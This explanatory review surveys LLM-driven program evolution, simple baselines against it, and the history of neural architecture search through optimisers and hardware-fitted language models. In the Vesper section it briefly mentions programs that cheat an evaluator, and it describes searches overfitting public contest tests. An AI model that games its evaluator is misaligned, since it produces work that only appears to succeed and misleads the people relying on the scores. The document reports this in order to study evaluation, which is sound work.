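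That program assigns experts to GPUs in a zigzag. Suppose eight experts with loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 must be divided among four GPUs. The program assigns the first four experts to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, then reverses direction and assigns the next four to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1. Every GPU ends up with a load of 9. Without the reversal, the loads would be 12, 10, 8 and 6. The zigzag is fast because an expert's GPU depends only on its rank, so the program can calculate every placement at once. The original algorithm has to place one expert before it can determine which GPU is least loaded for the next.

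The zigzag did not help when it first appeared and sometimes made the balance worse. It helped later, when the search began using it in several stages of the algorithm. An archive is meant to allow this kind of delayed success, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the search would have succeeded without one. Many other iterations were unproductive, especially those that tried new ways of choosing which experts to duplicate.

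The search took about five hours and cost less than $15, not counting the hours or days that researchers spend preparing a problem and its evaluator. Most of the improvement over the open-source version was already available to engineers, since the private version ran about 35 times faster. The search made the algorithm a further 13 times faster, but it might not achieve this every time. Cheng and colleagues ran each framework three times with each of two language models, and ShinkaEvolve's average scores on this task were 0.118 and 0.120, compared with 0.127 for the human reference. One summary in the paper also gives the speedup over the private version as fivefold rather than 13-fold.

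In the spot-instance case, a job has to finish by a deadline as cheaply as possible. Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than the normal price, but can take them back at any time. The best published policy compares the job's progress with a steady schedule and pays for a normal machine when the job falls behind. It also takes every spot machine on offer, however briefly that machine is likely to last. GEPA evolved a policy that tracks how long spot machines have been lasting and sometimes waits for a better one. It met every deadline in the simulator and saved 6% more on average than the published policy, and up to 35% more on individual records of machine availability. (A summary table in the same paper gives 7% and 16%.)

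The choice of framework mattered here, because OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve averaged worse than the published policy with both language models. But no framework was consistently ahead across all ten tasks. OpenEvolve gave the best result most often, in nine of the 20 combinations of task and language model.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's infrastructure

Google has used AlphaEvolve on the systems that train and run its own models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds several results to those in the 2025 announcement.

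| Part of the system | Reported effect | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% | 2025 |
| FlashAttention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| Data-centre scheduling | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | 2025 |
| Cache replacement policies | More efficient policies in two days instead of months | 2026 |
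| Spanner database | 20% less data written to storage for each request | 2026 |
| Compiler optimisation | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | 2026 |

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, often billions of times. The two training figures imply that the matrix multiplication kernel took up only around 5% of Gemini's training time, so a large improvement to it had a small effect on total training time. A cache replacement policy decides which data to discard when fast memory fills up. Google DeepMind reports how quickly the search found the new policies but not how much better they perform.

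The scheduling rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025, which is good evidence that it was useful. Google also valued it for being readable code. But Google chose which successes to report, and outsiders can't tell how many searches failed. Peran and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve's private infrastructure makes its results hard to replicate. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026, which may make replication easier (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

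Neither of Google DeepMind's announcements compares these infrastructure results with the best of many solutions that the same language models generated independently. Without that comparison, the announcements can't show how much of the gain came from evolution and how much from the models and the evaluator.

### Two simple baselines

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made such a comparison for other evolutionary systems. For their first baseline, random sampling, they gave a language model the same prompt repeatedly, so that no program influenced any other, then ran all the programs and kept the best.

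The second baseline, sequential sampling, starts with 20 programs. For each new program, it picks three at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation and adds them and their results to the prompt. After ten generations, it starts afresh. The model can build on earlier work, but programs aren't selected by score until the end, so a high-scoring program is no more likely to reach the next prompt than a low-scoring one.

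Gideoni and colleagues compared both baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. In each problem, a program must produce a list of numbers that proves a bound. For example, the "kissing number" is the maximum number of spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping, so an arrangement of 438 such spheres proves a lower bound of 438. Each method had a $20 budget per problem, used Gemini 2.5 models and received the same prompt, which contained little expert advice.

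| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
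| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

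Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The baselines also took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs at once.

Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so repeat runs could change those counts. The AlphaEvolve column isn't a fair comparison, because AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger. On the kissing number problem, none of the $20 searches got past 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 and mathematicians already knew one of 592. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery adds little at this budget, but weaker evidence about very long searches. However, Gideoni and colleagues cite later work on finding mathematical proofs, where experiments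 cost hundreds of dollars each and a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve.

The prompt clearly affected ShinkaEvolve's results on circle packing. Its usual prompt includes expert hints, such as making the circles different sizes and paying attention to the corners. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt. Both baselines, however, did slightly worse with the hints. When each system keeps its own prompt, it is easy to credit the pipeline with gains that came from what a person wrote in the prompt.

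Reformulating the problem had a larger effect than changing the search method. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. A(f) is the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For a certain class of functions, the product of A(f) and the same distance for the transform can't fall below some constant, so the product for any function in the class is an upper limit on that constant. AlphaEvolve and the $20 searches all searched functions built from the same four polynomials, and each lowered the known limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

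Gideoni and colleagues extended the formula to eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then each reached 0.3482 for $20. The earlier search space had not included these better functions. When Gideoni and colleagues instead restricted the search space by limiting the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. In both experiments, people set the search space, and none of the systems could change it.

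### Noisy scores

Gideoni and colleagues also tested the design of agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. The scaffolds had to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers searched for scaffolds with two evolutionary systems and with random sampling, evaluating each scaffold three times on the 30 questions from 2024. They then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

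On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of every scaffold found by search fell by more than 10%. The accuracy of a handwritten scaffold, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer, fell by only about 5%, and it beat all the others on those questions. The 2025 competition may have been harder, but that doesn't explain why the scaffolds found by search lost more accuracy. With so few questions, the scaffold with the highest score is often just lucky. Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three and found that they were less accurate on the 2024 questions than the searches had reported. In these evaluations, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from random sampling in 49% of comparisons.

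Improving the evaluation helped more than improving the search. Gideoni and colleagues tested every scaffold briefly, then retested only the most promising ones more thoroughly. Random sampling with this procedure found a scaffold that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

The baselines also did well in two kinds of programming competition. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, in six. Random sampling matched or beat it in only two. Almost none of the first attempts ran, so feedback was clearly necessary, and Gideoni and colleagues had to let both baselines repair errors before submitting a program. In ten optimisation contests with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve in eight.

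### What changes during a run

Final scores don't show which changes produced them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) therefore introduces EvoTrace, a record of every program, prompt and score in 121 runs. The runs, each 100 iterations long, cover four frameworks, five language models, six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest tasks.

A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and many edits belonged to more than one. The most common type was parameter tuning, which changes numbers in the code without changing the method. The most useful types were rarer. Edits that brought in an outside library had 3.6 times the odds of raising the score, and edits that made the program more efficient or changed its overall structure had about 1.6 times the odds. The library figure is the least certain because it comes from only 104 edits and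 because libraries were the only type where the model's labels agreed poorly with a human checker's.

In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the language model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same line of descent, usually about five iterations before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The same line can do a different job in a new program, so repeating it doesn't always mean retrying an old idea. Even so, the pattern suggests that the frameworks don't give the model enough information about what it has already tried.

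The chain of programs from the starting program to the best one had a median length of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the contests, so most of the 100 iterations produced programs outside that chain. Longer searches may accumulate more changes. Google DeepMind describes a sequence of 15 changes that led to one of AlphaEvolve's methods for finding matrix multiplication algorithms.

Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the progress on mathematical tasks came from parameter tuning. They treated a program as a structure s with a list of adjustable numbers θ. They took programs from the middle of a run, kept s fixed and tuned θ with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the scores so far to estimate which values are worth trying next. Each program received 24 evaluations.

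Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. Pelleriti and colleagues could compare 15 of them with the best score that evolution reached by the end of the run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one run on a problem about triangles, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a single program from the middle of that run reached 0.886.

So a language model is often an inefficient way to adjust numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues still needed the evolutionary run's earlier iterations, which produced the structures they tuned. Their experiment supports using evolution to find a structure and then an ordinary optimiser to tune its numbers.

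Progress on the contest tasks was less reliable than the search's scores indicated, because the search used public test cases and the contests rank programs on private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of framework and problem on the private cases and found that two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's improvements raised its private rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered its private rating by 1,610 points despite raising its public score.

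### More work on each candidate

The strongest case for a more elaborate system is Vesper, built by Ishibashi and colleagues. It replaces the single request to a language model with a coding agent that can read the whole project, run its program, and fix errors before submitting it. Vesper also has an optional step that rejects programs that cheat the evaluator.

Ishibashi and colleagues gave Vesper and OpenEvolve the same language model and 40 million tokens. On the circle-packing problem, Vesper produced 452 programs and scored 2.63599, while OpenEvolve produced 1,510 and scored 2.541. Vesper's tokens cost more, so Ishibashi and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with a cheaper model and let it spend as much money as Vesper had, about $392. It produced 4,239 programs and scored no higher than 2.502.

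This comparison covers only one problem, with two runs per setting, and OpenEvolve was a weak baseline. On the same problem, Gideoni and colleagues' sequential sampling, which uses no selection, reached 2.63590 for $20 with an older language model. That is within 0.0001 of Vesper's result, though the two studies used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Vesper's advantage over OpenEvolve also has little to do with evolution. Both systems used the same island settings, and Vesper used its extra tokens to test and repair each program. Ishibashi and colleagues also gave the agents a searchable record of all earlier attempts, but found no clear benefit.

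### Agents that test hypotheses

Flint's programming notes showed a person using a failed run to decide what to try next. If language models can do this too, they might need far fewer attempts than a search that receives only a score.

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent to write algorithms that find motifs, the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. In each round, the agent had to write a hypothesis, predict its score, write the code, and compare the result with the prediction. When progress stalled, a second agent proposed a different way of looking at the problem. The best algorithm outperformed STREME, a widely used tool, with an average accuracy score of 0.842 against 0.803 across 132 datasets, and ran 11 times faster.

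Smith then tested whether the scientific method had caused this success. Smith preregistered a plan to remove parts of the procedure and measure how much worse the results became, assuming that no simplified version would do better than the full one. Ten agents ran each version for 15 rounds, all with the same language model. For comparison, Smith collected about 200 independent attempts and calculated the best score to expect from 15 of them.

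| Method | Average best score after 15 attempts | Best program on a separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| 15 independent attempts | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | 0.874 |

The assumption was wrong. The full procedure did worse than independent attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. Its predictions did not improve during a run. In the versions that asked for predictions, the score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. The best version was a minimal loop that gave the model the problem, the evaluator, a starting program and its last attempt.

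The minimal loop's lead over independent attempts shows that iteration can raise the score a search is working on. But the lead disappeared on the separate benchmark, where the best programs from all three methods were almost equal. (Each figure in the last column is the highest of many programs scored on that benchmark, so all of them are probably somewhat too high.)

Giving agents their results for each dataset, one part of the scientific approach, did seem to help. Among agents working without the formal procedure, those that received these results averaged 0.861 at their best, and those that received only an overall score averaged 0.823. Detailed feedback may therefore be worth providing even if written hypotheses are not. All of these findings come from one task and one fairly inexpensive language model, GLM-4.7, and a stronger model might make better use of its own hypotheses.

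Smith also ran three open evolutionary frameworks on the motif problem. Their programs scored between 0.85 and 0.86 on the separate benchmark, slightly below the best independent attempt, even though OpenEvolve took about 1,000 evaluations to reach its best score. A modified version of one framework, CodeEvolve, produced the highest score in the study, 0.882, but repeat runs did not match it.

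## What has neural architecture search found that engineers had not?

Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically searches over the structure of a neural network, such as which layers it has and how they connect. Gradient descent still sets the weights of each candidate. NAS researchers compared search with random sampling years before Gideoni and colleagues did the same for program evolution, and found that engineers deserved much of the credit that earlier papers had given to search.

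### The three parts of a search

The 2018 survey *Neural Architecture Search* divides every method into a search space, a search strategy that picks the next candidate, and a performance estimate that serves as the evaluator by predicting how accurate a candidate will be. The simplest way to estimate accuracy is to train the candidate fully and test it on unseen data, but this takes a lot of computation.

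Most searches look for a cell, a small group of layers that the finished network repeats many times. Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, defined a set of cells small enough to train every one. Each cell has four nodes, which hold successive versions of the image, and an edge runs from each node to every later one, which makes six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations:

- a 3×3 convolution, which computes each new pixel from a 3×3 neighbourhood
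- a 1×1 convolution
- 3×3 average pooling, which averages the neighbourhood
- a skip connection, which passes the image on unchanged
- nothing, which removes the edge

Six edges with five options each give 5^6 = 15,625 cells. Dong and Yang fixed everything else by hand, including the number of copies of the cell in each network (15), the layer widths and the training procedure.

They then ran several search methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and retrained the chosen cells on two harder datasets. The table compares the results with those of a cell from ResNet, a well-known hand-designed network.

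| Cell | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet-16-120 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the space | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |
| Evolution, average of 500 searches | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| Random search, average of 500 searches | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| ResNet | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |

On CIFAR-10, the average evolved cell was no better than ResNet, and even a perfect search would have beaten ResNet by only 0.4 points. On the harder datasets, evolution beat ResNet by 1.0 and 1.9 points, and random search also beat it slightly. Search could therefore find some cells better than the one engineers had designed, but theirs was already close to the best.

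### The first searches and their cost

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started the modern interest in NAS. Zoph and Le trained one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters and which earlier layers to connect to it. A program built the network, trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured its accuracy on held-out images. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had produced accurate networks.

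The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, close to the 3.46% of DenseNet-BC, the best hand-designed network in the comparison. Surveys differ on how long the search took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, or 11,200 GPU-days, and *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal et al., 2018) replaced the controller with a simple evolutionary loop. The loop starts with 100 random networks. At each step it draws 25 of them at random, copies the most accurate, and either swaps one operation or reconnects one input in the copy. It trains the new network for 25 epochs, adds it to the population and removes the oldest network, regardless of its score. Removing the oldest stops a network with one lucky training run from dominating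 the search, because its design survives only if its descendants also score well.

Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same search space and training code. Evolution improved fastest early on. After 20,000 networks, evolution and reinforcement learning were about equally accurate, and both were ahead of random search. The evolved networks needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning. Each run used 450 GPUs for about a week.

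The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand-designed ones. An enlarged version set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. People chose the number of cells and filters for the enlarged version, and the search space came from earlier work by Zoph and others.

### Sharing weights

These searches trained each network from scratch, recorded its score and threw away its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that keeps the weights. ENAS builds one large network that contains every candidate as a subnetwork. If two candidates both apply a 3×3 convolution on the same edge, they use the same weights for it. Training one candidate therefore partly trains many others, and scoring a new candidate takes only a quick test with the existing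 weights. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, a more than thousandfold reduction in GPU time.

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) went further and removed the separate candidates from the search. It runs all the operations on an edge at once and adds up their outputs in adjustable proportions. An edge might pass on 0.5 of the convolution's output, 0.3 of the pooled image and 0.2 of the unchanged image. Because the proportions are continuous, gradient descent can adjust them. DARTS alternates between changing the weights to lower the loss on training images and changing the proportions to lower the loss on held-out images. At the end it keeps only the operations with the largest proportions and retrains the resulting network from scratch.

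Without the held-out images, the search did worse than random search. When Liu and colleagues adjusted weights and proportions on the same pool of images, the error rate rose to 4.16% with one procedure and 3.56% with another.

| Method | Search strategy | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning | 11,200 or 22,400 | 3.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
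| ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent, shared weights | 4 | 2.76% |
| DARTS authors' baseline | Best of 24 random networks | 4 | 3.29% |

Every row except the first used cutout, a training technique that hides part of each image, so the fall from 3.65% isn't all due to better structures. DARTS searches a space of about 10^18 structures, so 24 random ones are a rather small sample for a baseline.

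### Why shared weights can misrank candidates

Shared weights are a compromise between all the candidates that use them. If a convolution follows a pooling layer in one candidate and a skip connection in another, its shared weights suit neither candidate as well as weights trained for that candidate alone. A candidate can therefore score well because the shared weights happen to suit it, but be mediocre when trained separately.

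*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared candidates' rankings under shared weights with their rankings after separate training. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For 32 small recurrent networks, which process text word by word, tau averaged −0.004, so the shared weights gave no useful information about how the networks ranked after separate training. For convolutional cells with seven nodes, tau was 0.195, so the two rankings agreed on about 60% of pairs.

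They then ran the same search strategies with accurate scores from a benchmark of 423,624 convolutional cells that other researchers had already trained. The best cell from ten ENAS runs had a 7% chance of beating the best of ten random picks when the scores came from shared weights, and a 90% chance when the scores were accurate. For another method, NAO, the chance rose from 62% to 92%. The search strategies worked, but the scores from shared weights were too inaccurate to guide them well.

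The scores are also unstable. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) ranked 10,000 candidates with one set of shared weights, trained those weights for another tenth of an epoch, and ranked the candidates again. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.547, so nearly a quarter of all pairs changed order.

DARTS did badly in Dong and Yang's search space, where it settled on cells made entirely of skip connections, with an accuracy of only 54.3% on CIFAR-10. Dong and Yang suggest that this may be because Liu and colleagues had chosen its settings for a different space. Weight sharing doesn't always harm the search this much, since Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that trained the shared weights differently and found a strong correlation.

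### Checks against random choice

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search the same advantages as specialised methods. For their first baseline, they trained more than 700 random networks and stopped the weaker ones early, which cut the average GPU time per network from four hours to 19 minutes. The best network had an average error of 3.03%. For their second baseline, they trained shared weights on random candidates, used those weights to score thousands more, and retrained the best. That network's average error was 2.85%, compared with 2.78% when they ran DARTS themselves on a similar compute budget.

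The 0.07-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs, since six runs of the second baseline ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%. None of the 12 recent NAS papers that Li and Talwalkar checked released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, and most reported only the best network from what was apparently a single search.

Yu and colleagues set an even lower bar. They ran each method ten times and compared the networks it chose with ten random networks from the same space, without any selection among the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the random networks averaged 96.48%, DARTS 96.62%, ENAS 96.76% and NAO 96.86%. On a language task, NAO did worse than the random networks, and neither ENAS nor DARTS was distinguishable from them. (The image results look a little better as error rates, since NAO removed about a tenth of the remaining errors.)

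Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the test to eight methods and five image datasets. For each of the 40 combinations, they trained eight searched networks and eight random ones in the same way. The searched networks did worse on average in 13 combinations. Only one method, PDARTS, beat random choice on all five datasets, and the largest gain in any combination was 2.9%.

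"NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard" also explains why random networks do so well. In a sample of 214 networks picked at random from the DARTS space and trained, accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Changing only the random seed used in training changed the ranking of many networks. Replacing the carefully chosen operations with deliberately clumsy ones lowered average accuracy by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the overall arrangement of the cell mattered more than the operations inside it. Better training techniques, by contrast, added more than three points to the same kind of network.

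Engineers had therefore largely ensured a good result when they defined the search space, because they had left few bad designs in it. If nearly every network a search could choose is good, little of the chosen network's quality is due to the search. Search can still be useful, as the experiments with accurate scores show.

### Searching wider spaces

*AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues, gave the search more freedom so that engineers would build less of the answer into the search space. Its candidates were whole learning algorithms, written as short programs of basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part to set up memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. The search began with empty programs and used the same rule of removing the oldest candidate.

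Good programs are extremely rare in such a space, so random search, which had done well on cells, did far worse than evolution. Evolution discovered linear regression and then small neural networks trained by gradient descent. On simple image tasks it added techniques such as injecting noise into the inputs and averaging the weights over time. Engineers already knew these ideas. Evolution found them without being given layers or gradients as ready-made parts, but it produced nothing that replaced the standard methods.

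A later search from the same line of work started with a good program instead of an empty one and found something that people did use. Xiangning Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), evolved optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. They began with AdamW, the standard optimiser. The search returned a program with many redundant lines, which the researchers simplified by hand into an optimiser called Lion:

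- c = 0.9m + 0.1g
- w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)
- m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here g is the current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, w is a weight, η is the learning rate and λ shrinks large weights slightly. Apart from that shrinkage, every weight moves by the same amount, and the gradients determine only the direction. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two. It improved the accuracy of some image models by up to 2% on ImageNet, and Google adopted it for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

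Keller Jordan and colleagues developed Muon in 2024 by reasoning about what an update should look like. The weights of a layer form a matrix, and so do their averaged gradients, M. Jordan noticed that a few directions in M tend to be much larger than the rest, so an ordinary update changes the weights very little along the others. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the size of each direction. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, in which every direction has the same size. It computes this approximation with a few matrix multiplications because computing U and V exactly would be slow.

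Muon does to a whole matrix roughly what Lion does to each weight, because for a single number UVᵀ is its sign. Lion's search could in principle have found a similar rule, but a random edit is unlikely to introduce a matrix iteration with the right coefficients. Muon came from experiment as well as theory, since Jordan and colleagues tuned those coefficients numerically and tested the optimiser in timed training competitions.

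Muon has been more successful than Lion in large language models. Moonshot used a version of Muon in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, and Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5. Lion's best-known use in an openly documented language model is MosaicML's much smaller MPT-7B, from 2023. Developers of other large open models have mostly reported using AdamW.

### Fitting language models to hardware

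Training thousands of large language models to compare their structures would cost too much. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) lists this among the main obstacles to neural architecture search for language models, along with the difficulty of accounting for limits on speed and memory. Recent searches avoid some of the cost by starting with a trained model and changing its parts.

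Nvidia's Puzzle, which Akhiad Bercovich, Tomer Ronen and colleagues introduced in 2024, began with Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights. For each of its 80 layers, they prepared 54 combinations of parts that need less computation, for example with a narrower feed-forward block or no attention. They trained each replacement block to imitate the original and measured how much the model's performance dropped when they swapped it in. With 54 options per layer, there are 54^80, or about 10^138, possible models. Puzzle assumes that the effects of the swaps add up, so a standard integer-programming solver can pick the best combination within given memory and time limits without testing every model. The resulting model has 51 billion weights, runs about 2.2 times as fast and keeps 98.4% of the original's accuracy.

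Jet-Nemotron, also from Nvidia (2025), searched for the layers where full attention, which relates each word to every earlier word, matters most. It replaced the attention in most other layers with a kind that needs less computation. The researchers designed the replacement block by hand, while the search placed the remaining full-attention layers and set some of the sizes. The 2-billion-weight version matched similar small models on standard tests and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast, with the largest gains on very long inputs.

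Evolution is still used for smaller models. *LLMForge* (2026) evolves language models for phones and other small devices. A trained predictor estimates each candidate's quality, and a hardware model estimates how efficiently it would run. The search keeps every feasible candidate that no other beats on all objectives, so an engineer can choose between, for example, a faster model and a more accurate one. It can retrain the predictor during the search, which should help when evolution moves towards designs unlike those the predictor was trained on.

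Search is well suited to fitting an architecture to hardware, because the best structure depends on details of the particular chip that are tedious to reason about. All three systems still choose among variations of the transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models.

### Language models as architects

In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Yixiu Liu, Yang Nan and colleagues described ASI-Arch, a group of language-model agents that propose new designs, write the code, train the networks and analyse the results. The agents worked on linear attention, a family of alternatives to standard attention in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. They ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 designs that the researchers called state of the art.

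Critics thought the title of the ASI-Arch paper, "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", claimed too much. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, whereas ASI-Arch improved slightly on hand-designed baselines in small models, mostly by recombining known components such as gates and short convolutions. With so many noisy experiments, some designs will beat a baseline by luck. The results also don't show how much the agents' analysis helped compared with testing the same number of independent proposals. ASI-Arch is good evidence that agents can carry out architecture research from start to finish, but nobody has reported using one of its designs in a leading model.

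Coding agents have produced more practical results on training code. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training program of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model's predictions improve. This is close to the (1+1) EA, with a language model's edits in place of random flips. In about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept around 20, which together cut the time to train a larger model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agent mostly adjusted settings and fixed oversights, such as a missing scaling factor, in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand.

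*Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) describes a weakness in letting a small language model rewrite a network freely. Uzun and colleagues asked a model with 7 billion weights to change only the layer widths. Only 20 of its 220 networks passed the validity checks, because changing one width usually requires matching changes elsewhere. A conventional program that makes those matching changes automatically, which they had already built to create examples for the language model, had produced 1,129 valid networks.

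The best accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 25.0% to 31.1%, but Uzun and colleagues trained each network for only one epoch. Such early scores can be a poor guide to accuracy after longer training. When Li and Talwalkar trained four DARTS networks, the best after 100 epochs was the worst after 600.

In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a network in up to 160 attempts, and a conventional NAS method then tries up to 160 variations of selected parts. The paper reports the best variation separately from the language model's design, even when the variation is worse, so readers can see whether the second search improved on it.

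### Who designed current frontier models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the structure of their leading models, so the evidence comes mainly from open-weight models and older papers. It suggests that engineers made nearly all of the major architectural choices.

| Design choice | Origin |
|---|---|
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Engineers |
| Transformer with attention | Engineers |
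| Mixture-of-experts layers | Engineers |
| Sharing keys and values between attention heads to save memory | Engineers |
| SwiGLU feed-forward layers | Engineers, using an activation function that a search had also found |
| Squared ReLU activation, used in some Nvidia models | Program search |
| Muon optimiser | Engineers |
| Layer-by-layer trimming in Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models | Search, applied to a hand-designed model |

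The activation function in SwiGLU is the clearest result of automated search in most open models. It multiplies a number x by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x increases, giving x/(1 + e^−x). In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le found it by automatically combining simple functions, and named it Swish. Other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand. Noam Shazeer later used it in a gated layer, tested several variants and reported that they worked, but did not explain why.

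No published search has produced a replacement for the transformer that a leading laboratory adopted. Search has had more influence below the level of the architecture. For example, AlphaEvolve sped up kernels for Gemini, and search has helped fit finished models to particular chips.

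## When is a good score enough without knowing how the design works?

People accept a design based on three kinds of evidence. Tests give a statistical estimate of how often it fails. On some tasks, a separate program can check every answer before anyone uses it. Knowing how the parts produce the behaviour can show that a failure is impossible or very rare. A search by itself supplies only test evidence, because an evaluator's score is a test result.

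### How many tests does a low failure rate need?

Suppose a design fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. If testers draw n inputs independently from that same mix, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. When p is large, a long run of passes would be a remarkable coincidence, so testers can rule out any p that makes the chance smaller than 5%. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

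(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is one in 1,000 after 3,000 passes and one in a million after 3 million.

Bounding the failure rate at one in a billion takes 3 billion tests with no failures. That is 35 days of testing at a millisecond per test, or 95 years at a second per test. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so reaching one in a billion would then take over 50% more tests.

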